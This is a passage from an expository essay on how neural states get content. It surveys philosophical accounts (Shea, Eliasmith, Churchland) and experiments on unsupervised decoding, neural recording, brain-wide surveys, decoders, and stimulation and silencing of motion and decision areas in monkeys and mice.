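For cells that are far from both the senses and the muscles, Artiga turns to models of signalling from evolutionary game theory. In the simplest model, a sender observes which of two states the world is in and produces one of two signals. A receiver observes only the signal and performs one of two acts. Each state has one suitable act, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver performs it and 0 otherwise. The sender and receiver each have four possible strategies, which makes 16 combinations. Only two of these earn the payoff every time. The first signal goes with the first state in one of them and with the second state in the other. Either combination can evolve, and the signals have no meaning until one of them does.

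Now suppose a relay sits between the two players and turns each of the sender's signals into one of two signals of its own. There are 64 combinations of strategies, and four always succeed. In two of the four, the relay's first signal corresponds to the first state of the world, and in the other two it corresponds to the second. The relay is a simple central cell. It neither observes the world nor acts on it, yet its signals have a definite content once evolution has produced a successful combination. A cell can therefore have content about the world without direct contact with it, but that content depends on the state at one end of the chain, the act at the other, and a payoff determined by both. An observer who knew only how the relay transforms its inputs could not tell which state its first signal stood for.

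### Success at a task

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, does not appeal to consumers, partly because it is hard to find a principled way of identifying them in a brain. The account starts from a system's *task functions*. These are, roughly, outcomes that the system reaches reliably from a range of starting points, and that have persisted because natural selection or learning favoured them or because they helped the system to survive. A component of the system represents the condition in the world whose correlation with that component directly explains how the system performs its task functions. The explanation is direct if it does not rely on a further correlation between that condition and another one.

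In Shea's toy example, a device moves along a line until it reaches a power source. A component *r* varies with the device's position and a component *t* with the position of the power source. A third component, δ, takes the value *t* − *r* and controls a fourth, which drives the motor. If the device is at 3 and the power source is at 10, δ is 7 and the device moves forward. When δ reaches 0, the device stops. Like a central cell, δ is directly connected only to other components. On Shea's rule, δ represents the distance to the power source because its correlation with that distance explains how the device gets there.

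Suppose a lamp at one end of the workbench makes the line brighter at that end. Then *r* also correlates with the brightness at the device. But this correlation helps to explain the device's success only if one adds that brightness varies with position, so "brightness" is not the content of *r*. Shea suggests a rough test. If *r* is sometimes wrong, one can ask strengthening which correlation would most improve the device's performance. A closer match with position would help more than a closer match with brightness, because brightness is an imperfect guide to position. The same reasoning favours Millikan's side in the dispute about the frog, because a correlation with small dark things explains the frog's survival only if one adds that such things are usually food.

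ALCOVE, an artificial network that learns to sort objects into categories, is a harder case for the rule. Shea supposes that training has taught it to put each object into box A or box B. Its input units respond to features such as size and brightness, its output units control the sorting, and each unit in the middle layer responds mainly to one particular object. When the middle unit for object 1 is active, the object is more likely to have certain visible features, to be object 1, to belong to category A, and to end up in box A.

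The middle unit might represent any of these. Shea chooses "object 1" because the network's success then makes sense as a series of different steps, from features to a particular object and from that object to its category. If the middle unit already represented "category A", the last step would be redundant. The test of strengthening a correlation does not decide between the object and the category here. Confusing two objects from category A does not harm the sorting, so a closer match with either the object or the category would improve performance equally.

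A critic such as Egan might object that the choice then depends on which explanation a scientist finds most useful. Shea replies that content depends on which correlations help cause success, whatever anyone's interests. If causal explanation did depend on interests, every science would have the same problem. This answer works well for position and brightness, where one correlation is plainly useful only because of the other. It is less convincing for the middle unit of ALCOVE, whose correlations with the object and with its category both contribute to the sorting. Shea also accepts that some indeterminacy remains. Nothing in the toy device's history distinguishes "power source" from "place worth reaching", so *t* may represent either.

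Applying the rule depends heavily on the periphery. An observer can choose "object 1" for ALCOVE's middle unit only after learning what the input units respond to, what the output units do with the objects, and which kinds of sorting the training rewarded. The rule may spare the observer from following each route separately, because a good hypothesis about the whole procedure suggests what the intermediate states should be.

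Shea points out that brain-imaging researchers already work in much this way. In one type of experiment, people choose repeatedly between pictures whose chances of paying out change over time. The researchers list several procedures that could have produced the choices. For each procedure, they calculate the quantities it would need on every trial, such as the expected reward. They then look for brain areas where activity rises and falls with those quantities, and check that the areas have suitable connections. They don't have to trace an area's connections all the way to the eye and the hand. But they know what each person saw, chose and won, and they can only test the procedures they have thought of. Shea adds that such studies concentrate too much on how activity correlates with stimuli and rewards received, when its correlation with actions and their results is just as relevant.

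### The strongest statistical dependence

A simpler rule would use correlation alone. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, proposes that a neural response means whatever it depends on most strongly across all stimulus conditions. One measure of this dependence is how much one event changes the probability of another. If a cell is active 10 per cent of the time overall but 80 per cent of the time when a dog is in view, the dog makes activity eight times as likely, a dependence of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An experimenter could estimate these probabilities without knowing any of the connections between the eye and the cell.

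Eliasmith applies the rule to H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system. Over all conditions, its firing depends most strongly on how fast things move horizontally across the visual field, so that is what the firing means. A quick succession of flashes can give the illusion of movement and make H1 fire. On that occasion the firing depends most strongly on the flashes, which Eliasmith calls its referent, meaning what the response is about at the time. The content is still that something is moving at a certain speed, which is false. Unlike Dretske's early theory, Eliasmith's allows for error, because it separates what the firing usually depends on from what it depended on this time.

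The word "strongest" creates a problem, however, because flashes also make H1 fire, so its firing depends even more strongly on "movement or flashes" than on movement. Eliasmith recognises that treating velocities and flashes as separate sets of causes needs justification. The rule must restrict which conditions are eligible, as Shea's test does by counting only correlations with natural properties. That restriction would not help with the alarm signal that fires at every passing shadow, because the signal depends more strongly on shadows than on predators.

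The rule has a further difficulty with central cells, because they depend most strongly on their neighbours. Suppose a yes-or-no signal passes through five steps, each of which reverses it 5 per cent of the time. The last cell then agrees with the one before it 95 per cent of the time but with the stimulus only about 80 per cent of the time. Without a further restriction, the rule would give the cell a content about the previous cell, much like Cao's "I'm active". Eliasmith avoids this by requiring the referent to lie outside the part of the world that the theory describes as computing, which means outside the nervous system. The requirement is sensible, but it reintroduces the periphery by stipulation, since one must already know where the nervous system ends to apply the rule.

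Even outside the nervous system, there are still several candidates for the content of a brain state. When someone sees a dog in a field, the activity in their brain depends on the light reaching the eye as well as on the dog. Eliasmith replies that the activity doesn't depend much on any particular photons, since it continues after the retina absorbs them, which happens almost at once. The content could instead be all the light that has ever bounced off the dog and was about to enter the eye, but that collection is hard to specify without mentioning the dog. Dogs also bark, smell and feel furry, and the dog is what these effects have in common.

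The remaining reply appeals to effects. Eliasmith notes that the brain's later processing treats what it has detected as something that might be vicious, which makes sense for a dog but not for a set of photons. Eliasmith's theory includes use from the start. Use helps determine, for example, that cells early in the visual system represent features at a place on the retina, while activity several stages later represents an object wherever it appears. Measuring dependence may therefore save an interpreter from tracing the routes into a cell, but it does not show what the brain does with the cell's signal, which the reply about dogs relies on.

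### A place in a space of similarities

The rules so far link each state individually to something in the world. Paul Churchland, a Canadian philosopher known for using neuroscience to rethink the mind, instead proposes that a state gets its meaning from its position relative to other states in a *state space*. The state space of a population of neurons has one axis for each neuron's firing rate, so every pattern of activity is a point in it. With two neurons, the space is a plane. If one face produces rates of 40 and 8 impulses per second, a second face 36 and 11, and a chair 10 and 48, then the first face's point is 5 units from the second face's and 50 from the chair's.

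This looks like what an interpreter needs, because an interpreter can measure distances between patterns of activity without knowing what caused them. Fodor and Lepore replied that a position has meaning only if the axes do. In a space for colour with axes for light and dark, red and green, and blue and yellow, one point might stand for a dull orange. Without the names of the axes, it is just a point with three coordinates. If the names come from what the neurons respond to, the theory depends on causal connections with the world after all, and it has not explained how those connections give the axes their meaning. Fodor and Lepore also asked how two people could share a concept if their brains have different numbers of neurons, since their state spaces would then have different numbers of axes.

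Churchland's answer to the second point was to compare distances and ignore the axes. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000), in *Content and Cluster Analysis*, trained artificial networks to classify colours. The networks encoded their input differently and had different numbers of units in the middle. The distances between their inner states were still closely correlated, so colours that were close together for one network tended to be close together for another. This is a good reply to the worry about different numbers of neurons. But to make the comparison, Laakso and Cottrell had to present the same colours to both networks and label each state with the colour that produced it.

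Whether distances could identify states without labels depends on how regular the space is. Suppose two brains each have four states and an observer wants to match them up, which can be done in 24 ways. If the four points form a square, eight of the 24 preserve all the distances, because a square can be turned and flipped without changing its shape. If all six distances between the points are different, only one matching works. The two-channel insect was hard to interpret because its channels were perfectly symmetrical, and an irregular space might not have that problem.

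Even a unique match gives a state content only if something makes it the right match. Shea observes that the pebbles scattered on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India began. As Egan remarked, mappings are easy to come by. The Survey's map was far more useful because its readers could easily see distances on paper, which corresponded to distances on the ground that mattered to the colonial government. Shea therefore requires that a system's processing respond to the relation between its states, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to the system's task.

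Place cells in the rat's hippocampus appear to meet both requirements. Each fires when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. Before a rat sets off, its place cells may fire in the order of the route it is about to take. If, as Shea supposes, the rat compares several such sequences and follows the shortest, it is using the links between cells as a stand-in for distances between places. *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues, however, that no one has yet observed a map-like or model-like representation in neural activity at any scale.

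In Shea's account, a place cell represents a location because it correlates with that location, and the links between cells add information about distance. But Shea also imagines adding a cell that is linked to the other place cells but has no response to location of its own. It would represent a place because of its links alone, as an unnamed dot on a map marks a definite spot if the map also shows London. This seems right, and it suggests that structure has a more modest role, in which a pattern of similarities can extend a few labels to many other states. It is a separate question whether a brain's states are ever irregular enough for an observer to begin with no labels at all.

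### Reading content from the shape of activity

Several experiments have tried something close to this. A decoder normally learns from neural activity paired with the movement or stimulus that went with it. In *A Cryptography-Based Approach for Movement Decoding*, Eva Dyer and colleagues (2017) did without these pairs. They had recordings from the motor cortex of three monkeys that either reached for targets or exerted force without moving, along with data on how such movements are typically distributed. They used the fact that some movements are more common than others, much as a code-breaker uses the frequencies of letters.

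Their method reduces the activity of many neurons to a few dimensions, which gives a cloud of points, and then looks for a way of turning and flipping the cloud that makes it resemble the typical cloud of movements. Dyer and colleagues measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Here p and q are the two distributions, and the divergence is 0 only if they are the same. For example, if half of a monkey's reaches go left and a candidate alignment puts three-quarters of them there, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. The alignment with the smallest divergence becomes the decoder. It performed about as well as decoders trained on pairs.

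This method works only if the movements are uneven. If a monkey reached equally often and in the same way in eight evenly spaced directions, there would be 16 equally good alignments, eight rotations of the cloud and eight of its mirror image, and 15 of them would get the directions wrong. The method also requires knowing in advance that the activity concerns arm movements, and what those movements are usually like. This is a lot of knowledge about the periphery, although it is general and does not involve any particular impulse. The motor cortex is also fairly close to the muscles, so success there does not show that the method would work for a more central area.

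Head-direction cells are further from the muscles. Each fires most when an animal faces a particular way, wherever it is. Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *The Intrinsic Attractor Manifold and Population Dynamics of a Canonical Cognitive Circuit across Waking and Sleep*, analysed recordings of these cells from the thalamus of mice. They treated each moment's activity as a point in state space and used a mathematical method for detecting holes and loops in clouds of points. The points formed a ring. Chaudhuri and colleagues then fitted a curve to the ring and measured how far along it each point lay. This distance closely followed the direction of the mouse's head, which they had not used to find the ring.

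A ring has no natural starting point, and its shape does not indicate which direction is clockwise. Counting only whole degrees, there are 360 possible starting points and two possible directions, so the ring can be labelled in 720 ways. To compare the ring with the mouse's behaviour, the researchers had to choose the labelling that fitted the measured head directions. Knowing the head direction for one point on the ring would reduce the 720 possibilities to two, and knowing it for a second point would decide between them, unless the two points were exactly opposite. This requires far less information than labelling every cell. But a ring could equally represent the time of day or the stages of a stride, so its shape alone could not show that it was about the head.

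The ring also appeared during rapid eye movement sleep, when activity moved around it although the mouse was not turning its head. If the researchers had recorded only sleeping mice, they would have found the same ring but had no current behaviour to compare it with.

Later work found a more elaborate shape in the activity of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places that form a triangular pattern across the floor of an enclosure. Richard Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal Topology of Population Activity in Grid Cells*, recorded from hundreds of these cells in rats and found that the joint activity of cells with the same spacing lay on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. As a rat moved across the floor, this joint activity moved across the torus. A torus is much more distinctive than a ring and would lead an informed observer to suspect a repeating map of a surface.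 But because the pattern repeats, each point on the torus corresponds to many places on the floor. Even with the torus fully labelled, an observer could tell from these cells where the rat was within a tile of the pattern, but not which tile it was in.

Researchers can also get the missing labels from another brain. In *Revealing Neural Correlates of Behavior Without Behavioral Measurements*, Alon Rubin and colleagues (2019) recorded from the hippocampus of mice that ran back and forth along a track. They grouped moments by how similar the activity was and recovered a shape that matched the mouse's progress along the track, without using any measurements of position. They could also describe each cell by where it fired within this shape, which gave a description resembling the usual one of a place cell. The shape was similar from mouse to mouse, so they could use data from one mouse to decode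 the behaviour of another.

The second mouse then needs no labels of its own only because the first one has them. An observer without labels could still work out that the activity ran along a path and back again. But if the two ends of the track were alike for the mouse, the observer could not tell from the activity's shape which end was which. Rubin and colleagues also found that activity in the prefrontal cortex followed an unexpected variable, which they called "trajectory phase", roughly how far the mouse had got through its current run. This is an advantage of starting from the activity, since a researcher who tests only for familiar variables may miss an unfamiliar one. But the researchers still needed the mouse's behaviour to work out what the new variable was.

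Genji Kawakita and colleagues (2025), in *Is My "Red" Your "Red"?*, asked people to judge how similar pairs of colours were, using 93 colours. They then tried to match one group's colours with another's from the similarities alone, without assuming that red should go with red. The best match between groups with typical colour vision paired the colours correctly, but colour-blind participants' judgements could not be aligned with those of the typical groups. The judgements of people with typical vision are therefore irregular enough to rule out a simple swap of red and green. As with the mice, one group's colours can be labelled from the other's, but a person who had only two unlabelled tables of similarities would learn that they matched without learning that they concerned colour.

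Artificial systems have produced the most impressive matches. A computer can represent a word as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues, 2018) aligned such spaces for different languages without a dictionary. Its best method translated English words into Spanish correctly about 82 per cent of the time. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić, 2018) then showed that the approach failed almost completely for English and Finnish, whose spaces have less similar shapes. It became much more reliable when it started from words spelled the same in both languages, which serve the same purpose as the known headings on the ring.

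Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to whole passages of text in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a piece of text, and different models produce different lists for the same text. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between two models' embeddings without giving it any pairs of embeddings of the same text. The training rewarded translations that were hard to distinguish from the second model's own embeddings, that returned to the original when translated back, and that kept the distances between texts. In the best cases, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. For some pairs of models, the translator matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without a mistake.

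The symmetry breaks here because what people write is uneven. Some subjects come up far more often than others, and some often appear together while others rarely do. Both models learned from large amounts of human writing, so both picked up much the same irregular pattern. This is the strongest support so far for Churchland's idea, since it shows that a state's place among thousands of others can be enough to identify its counterpart in another system. It also answers part of Fodor and Lepore's objection, because translating doesn't require knowing what any axis stands for.

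But Jha and colleagues could run the second model. They could feed it any sentence and see which embedding came out, so its embeddings already had an interpretation. This helped them recover some information about the original texts from as many as 80 per cent of the documents for certain pairs of models. If nobody knew which texts had gone into either model, the same method would still match the two sets of embeddings, but an observer could not interpret either set.

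## Recording, stimulating and rewiring central brain areas

A neuroscientist usually has plenty of labels, unlike someone faced with two unlabelled sets of embeddings. Experimenters choose what an animal sees, film what it does and record from hundreds of its cells at once. They often say that the cells represent a face, a direction or a decision, but they do not all mean the same thing by "represent". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three senses of the word in *Use and usability*.

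In the least demanding sense, a brain state represents whatever it carries information about, or statistically depends on. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. In a stricter sense, the information must also be relevant to the animal's goals or in a form that other parts of the brain could use. In the most demanding sense, the brain actually uses the state, so that changing it would change the animal's behaviour or the activity of other parts of its brain.

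The last sense is close to Dennett's effect condition, and an example from Baker and colleagues shows why effects matter. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the left for a cup on the right. The activity in their visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as it did without the glasses, because each position still produces its own pattern. If representing meant only carrying information, the brain would contain no mistake to explain why the hand went the wrong way.

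Recordings can show that a state carries information, and some analyses suggest whether that information is in a usable form. Showing that the brain uses it generally requires an intervention. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster about which sense of "representation" they used in their thinking and which they used in their publications. Some used a less demanding sense in their publications than in their thinking, and nobody did the reverse. So a researcher who reports only a correlation may well believe that the brain uses the signal.

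### What makes a cell fire

In the simplest recording experiment, a researcher varies one feature of a stimulus and plots how fast a cell fires, which gives a tuning curve. Suppose a cell fires 60 times a second when dots drift to the right, 35 times when they drift 45 degrees above or below that direction, and 5 times when they drift left. Physiologists would say the cell prefers rightward motion. A rate of 35 does not distinguish up-and-right motion from down-and-right, but the firing rate of a second cell that prefers upward motion would.

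In *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette raises a more serious problem, which is that the rate may also depend on features that the experimenter kept constant. Suppose one type of cone, a colour receptor in the eye, absorbs 40 per cent of the light at one wavelength and 20 per cent at a longer one. If every flash contains 100 photons, the cone absorbs 40 or 20 of them, and the wavelength can be inferred from its response. But it also absorbs 40 photons from a flash of 200 at the longer wavelength. An animal with only this type of cone would therefore be colour-blind, even though the cone has a tuning curve for wavelength.

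Brette also objects to treating impulses as symbols at all, since they are events that act on other cells. An observer can accept this objection, and Hutto and Myin's warning about treating information as stuff, and still ascribe content on the basis of a cell's causes and effects. Experimenters can reduce the more practical problem of the constant feature by varying more features, but even a thorough tuning curve can be labelled in more than one way. Baker and colleagues point out that a cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one might represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture.

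### Cells that respond to combinations

In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, researchers can miss what a cell responds to if they vary one feature at a time. MIT's *Complex brain function depends on flexibility* quotes the neuroscientist Earl Miller on finding many prefrontal neurons that did not fit the traditional scheme of "one message per neuron". These cells have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of conditions. One might fire for a certain picture only if a monkey saw it first and will have to pick it out later.

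A simple maze shows why such cells are useful. A mouse sees a black or a white cue, runs on, and must then turn towards the arm of the same colour. Cell M fires if the mouse remembers black, and cell L fires if the black arm is on the left. The mouse should turn right when exactly one of these cells is firing. A motor cell that just adds up its inputs from M and L can't produce this behaviour, because if either input alone makes it fire, both together will too.

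Now add a cell C that fires only when M and L both fire. A "turn right" cell with a threshold of 1 can count M and L as +1 each and C as −2:

| Mouse remembers | Black arm is on the | M | L | C | Total | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Black | Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| White | Left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| White | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |

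There are 16 ways to divide these four situations into those in which a cell fires and those in which it stays silent. A threshold cell connected only to M and L can produce 14 of them, and one also connected to C can produce all 16.

Mattia Rigotti, Miller, Stefano Fusi and colleagues (2013) studied real cells of this kind in *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks*. They analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal cells in monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. The different pictures and two types of memory test made 24 conditions. If the 24 patterns of activity are sufficiently independent, a single threshold cell could learn any of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways of dividing the conditions in two. Rigotti and colleagues removed each cell's average preference for one type of test from the data, and could still tell from the remaining responses which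 test a monkey was taking. When the monkeys made mistakes, the patterns had fewer independent dimensions. This suggests the monkeys relied on the mixed responses, but a lapse of attention might have caused both the mistakes and the change in the patterns.

It is not obvious what C is about. Judging by its causes, it might mean "I saw black, and the black arm is on the left". Judging by its effect, which is to stop the mouse from turning right, it might mean "the reward is on the left". But C is inactive in the other situation in which the reward is on the left, so it can't be the mouse's only signal for that. The first label describes the situation and the second describes what follows from it for the mouse, so they don't conflict in the way that "food here" and "something harmful here" do. If C took part in several tasks, its effects might differ between them, and it might be simpler to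 ascribe content to the whole pattern across M, L and C.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes an experiment in which mice had to combine a memory with what they saw to choose left or right. The researchers used light to silence different areas of cortex and found that the mice needed a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas towards the back of the brain, most of all when they had to combine the memory with the view. In these areas they recorded cells that fired for a single combination of memory and view, and a fairly small number of these cells accurately indicated the direction of the reward. Silencing gives better evidence than recording alone that the brain uses this activity, but it shows only that the mice needed these areas, not that they needed these particular cells.

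### A survey of the mouse brain

Researchers usually record where they already expect to find something. To avoid this, 12 laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory collaboration trained mice on the same task and placed probes across the brain in a grid. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of 621,733 units from 139 mice, in 279 brain areas. A unit may combine impulses from several cells, but 75,708 of the units were clearly single neurons.

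A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mice turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. Sometimes the patch was faint or invisible. For long stretches it was four times as likely to appear on one side as the other, so the mice could do better than chance even when there was nothing to see. They were right on about 81 per cent of all trials and 59 per cent of those with an invisible patch.

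Because the mice chose correctly 81 per cent of the time, a cell that followed only the mouse's choice would also predict the side of the patch about that often, and a careless analyst would call it visual. Meshulam and colleagues therefore compared trials that differed in just one respect, for example trials with the same choice but patches on different sides. Only 0.5 per cent of neurons fired differently depending on the side of the patch in the first tenth of a second after it appeared. About 4 per cent fired differently depending on the coming choice in the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved.

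Signals about the patch reached the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after 42. They reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 to 120 milliseconds. Signals about the choice were widespread, and some of the strongest were in the hindbrain, which is better known for controlling movement. Meshulam and colleagues could tell from activity in nearly every area whether the mouse had just received a reward. They could estimate the speed of the wheel from activity in 163 of the 201 areas with enough cells for the main analysis.

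Mice lick when water arrives, and the response to reward included a rhythm of about 10 cycles a second that was closely related to licking. Some of the activity may therefore concern the tongue, so the response doesn't establish that nearly the whole brain represents reward. The choice signals came before any detectable movement of the wheel, so they can't be feedback from the paws. They might help make the decision, prepare the movement, or carry information to other areas about a movement already chosen. The survey shows where the information is, but Meshulam and colleagues note that animals can sometimes do without regions that carry it.

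### Decoders trained on examples

Most headlines about mind reading concern decoders trained on labelled examples. *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Researchers treat the brain activity at each moment as a point in a state space, with one axis for each place measured, and label the point with what the person was looking at, such as "face" or "house". An algorithm finds a boundary between the two groups of points, and the researchers test that boundary on activity that wasn't used to find it.

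A linear decoder multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + b

Here r₁ to rₙ are the measurements, and the algorithm sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. A positive score might mean "face" and a negative one "chair". In the earlier state-space example, the firing rates were 40 and 8 for the first face, 36 and 11 for the second, and 10 and 48 for the chair. With weights of 1 and −1 and no constant, the faces score 32 and 25 and the chair scores −38.

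A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of neural activity, much like the sum that Dennett's simplified neuron compares with its threshold. If the decoder succeeds, a single cell with the right connections could in principle make the same distinction, which is why many neuroscientists treat linear decoding as a test of whether information is usable. The test helps explain what later visual areas do. The retina's output already contains the information about an object's identity that these areas receive from it, since processing can't add information. Baker and colleagues point out that the later stages put this information into a form that a linear decoder can use. The test is only approximate, because real neurons can do more than add up their inputs, and each connects to only some of the cells available to the decoder.

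Decoders now produce whole sentences. Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Continuous Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings*, had three people each listen to 16 hours of stories in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen. These changes are so slow that a single image may reflect more than 20 words. The researchers therefore used a language model to propose continuations of the text, predicted the brain activity that each would produce, and kept those whose predictions best fitted the recordings. When one speaker said "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". At 72 to 82 per cent of the moments tested, its output resembled the actual story more than would be expected by chance. A decoder trained on other people's brain recordings did little better than chance.

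In *Mind Captioning* (2025), Tomoyasu Horikawa produced descriptions of short silent videos from the brain activity of six people who watched them. The descriptions were enough to pick the right video from 100 about half the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. When people only remembered a video, the best results were close to 40 per cent. The method worked almost as well without data from the brain's language areas, so it did not depend on the viewers describing the videos to themselves.

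Both methods need labelled examples, which are the words of the stories in one case and written captions for the videos in the other. Both also rely on language models for fluency, so the decoded sentence about learning to drive would be grammatical whatever the format of the brain activity. That sentence implies more than the listener heard, since someone without a licence may have been taking lessons for months. Dennett's caution about the word "steak" applies here too, because the decoder would produce a sentence even if the brain state had no parts that corresponded to words.

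The labels may even depend on an agreement that has nothing to do with the brain. Rathkopf and colleagues discuss a way for patients who can't move to answer questions, in which a patient counts backwards from 100 to say "yes", which raises activity in a language area, and imagines a placid lake to say "no". A decoder that labels the first kind of activity "yes" may be perfectly accurate, but "no" would be just as accurate if doctor and patient had agreed on the opposite. Rathkopf and colleagues don't count this as mind reading, because the patient deliberately uses the activity as a conventional sign. An observer who traced the activity's causes and effects without knowing of the agreement might discover only that the patient was counting.

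### Why successful decoding is not enough

In *Decoding the Brain*, J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein (2019) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They object that a decoder may use differences between patterns even if no other part of the brain responds to those differences. The researcher's algorithm can compare any two measurements, including measurements of signals that the brain's own connections never bring together.

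In *Only Some Spatial Patterns of fMRI Response Are Read Out in Task Performance* (2007), Mark Williams, Sabrina Dang and Nancy Kanwisher asked people to judge which category a briefly shown shape belonged to. The researchers could decode the category from fMRI responses in both early visual areas and the lateral occipital complex, a later area that responds to objects. The response patterns were more distinct when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes, but only in the later area. How clearly the early areas carried the information seemed to make no difference to the answers.

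Ritchie and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a decoder also predicts behaviour. If the brain separates faces from houses with a boundary similar to the decoder's, people should be slower to classify a picture that evokes a pattern of activity close to that boundary. This test is a good way to rule out patterns that the brain ignores, but it can't rule out a pattern that only accompanies the one the brain uses, as a speedometer reading accompanies a car's speed without driving the wheels. Even perfect decoding of the locust's wing position would leave that possibility open.

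The critics have shown that decoding information from a brain area is, by itself, weak evidence that the brain uses that information, but they have not shown that decoding is worthless. If a decoder succeeds in one area and fails in another, researchers may be able to use the difference to decide where to intervene. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the information may be there in another form, or in activity too brief or too localised for the scanner to detect.

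### Stimulating the cells that respond to motion

In the middle temporal area (MT) of the visual cortex, more than 90 per cent of cells respond selectively to the direction of motion. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, review experiments that tested MT by recording from it, damaging it and stimulating it. Monkeys watched a display in which some of the dots drifted together while the rest moved at random. They then looked at one of two lights to report the direction of drift, and received a drink if they were right. The task was harder when fewer dots drifted together.

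Newsome and colleagues calculated how well an observer could judge the direction of motion by comparing the response of one recorded MT cell with that of an imaginary partner that preferred the opposite direction. For 76 per cent of 60 cells, the weakest motion that this observer could reliably detect was within a factor of two of the monkey's limit. After a small injection destroyed part of MT, the monkeys needed three to eight times as many dots drifting together to judge the direction, but only in the half of the visual field that the damaged side served. They could still judge the orientation of stripes as well as before.

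Damage does not show what the cells contribute, because MT might only have kept some other area active, as the locust's stretch receptors keep up its wingbeat. To find out, the researchers passed a tiny current through an electrode on half of the trials, exciting a small cluster of MT cells while the dots were on the screen. This method relied on neighbouring MT cells preferring similar directions.

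The current significantly changed the monkeys' judgements at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of those 30, it made them more often report the direction that the stimulated cells preferred. If the current had pushed judgements in a random direction at each site, the chance of at least 29 of the 30 going this way would have been about one in 35 million. In one experiment the current had the same effect as adding 7.7 per cent more dots drifting in the preferred direction, and in another the same effect as adding 20.1 per cent. Stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart pushed judgements in opposite directions.

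Two facts count against the explanation that the current simply made the monkeys look at one of the lights. The position of the lights varied between experiments along with the cells' preferred direction, and the current had little or no effect when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells did not respond to. If the current were just triggering eye movements, its effect should not depend on where the dots were. "Motion to the right, in this part of the view" therefore fits both the causes and the effects of the activity, and it is one of the best-supported ascriptions of content in neuroscience.

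As with the frog's signal, the evidence allows more than one wording of the content. The monkeys used the signal for only one purpose. Outside the laboratory, it may help a monkey follow an insect or avoid a branch, and "something is moving to the right" might suit those uses better.

In a 1998 touch experiment, monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, one after the other, and reported which was faster. The experimenters then replaced the second vibration with pulses of current to cells in the touch cortex that normally fire in time with vibrations. The monkeys compared the current with the first vibration about as well as they had compared two real vibrations, even though both frequencies changed from trial to trial. Irregular pulses worked almost as well as regular ones of the same average frequency, so for this task the average rate seemed to matter more than the exact timing.

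The monkeys' success shows that stimulating these cells can provide enough information to compare two frequencies. It does not show that the current felt like a vibration, because the monkeys only had to indicate which frequency was higher. People who receive similar stimulation often describe an artificial tingling or buzzing, and a person could probably judge the frequency of a buzz without mistaking it for something touching a finger.

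### Silencing an area full of decisions

MT sends signals towards the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, which lies between the visual areas and those that control the eyes. While a monkey watches the dots, many LIP cells fire faster and faster if the monkey is going to look towards a certain place. Their firing rate rises more steeply when the motion is stronger. A running total of the evidence should rise in the same way, so many neuroscientists concluded that LIP calculates the decision or at least reflects the calculation.

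Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared the two areas in two monkeys. They first measured each cell's choice probability, which is the probability that the cell fires more on a random trial ending in one choice than on a random trial ending in the other, when the stimuli are the same. A cell unrelated to the choice has a value of 0.5. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so judging by correlation, one would expect LIP to matter more.

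Katz and colleagues then injected a drug that stops cells from firing and used electrodes to confirm that the cells had gone quiet:

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to the direction of motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

The drug had clearly reached working cells in LIP. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9 percentage points less often and aimed at it less accurately. These effects suggest that LIP activity has more to do with choosing where to look than with judging the dots.

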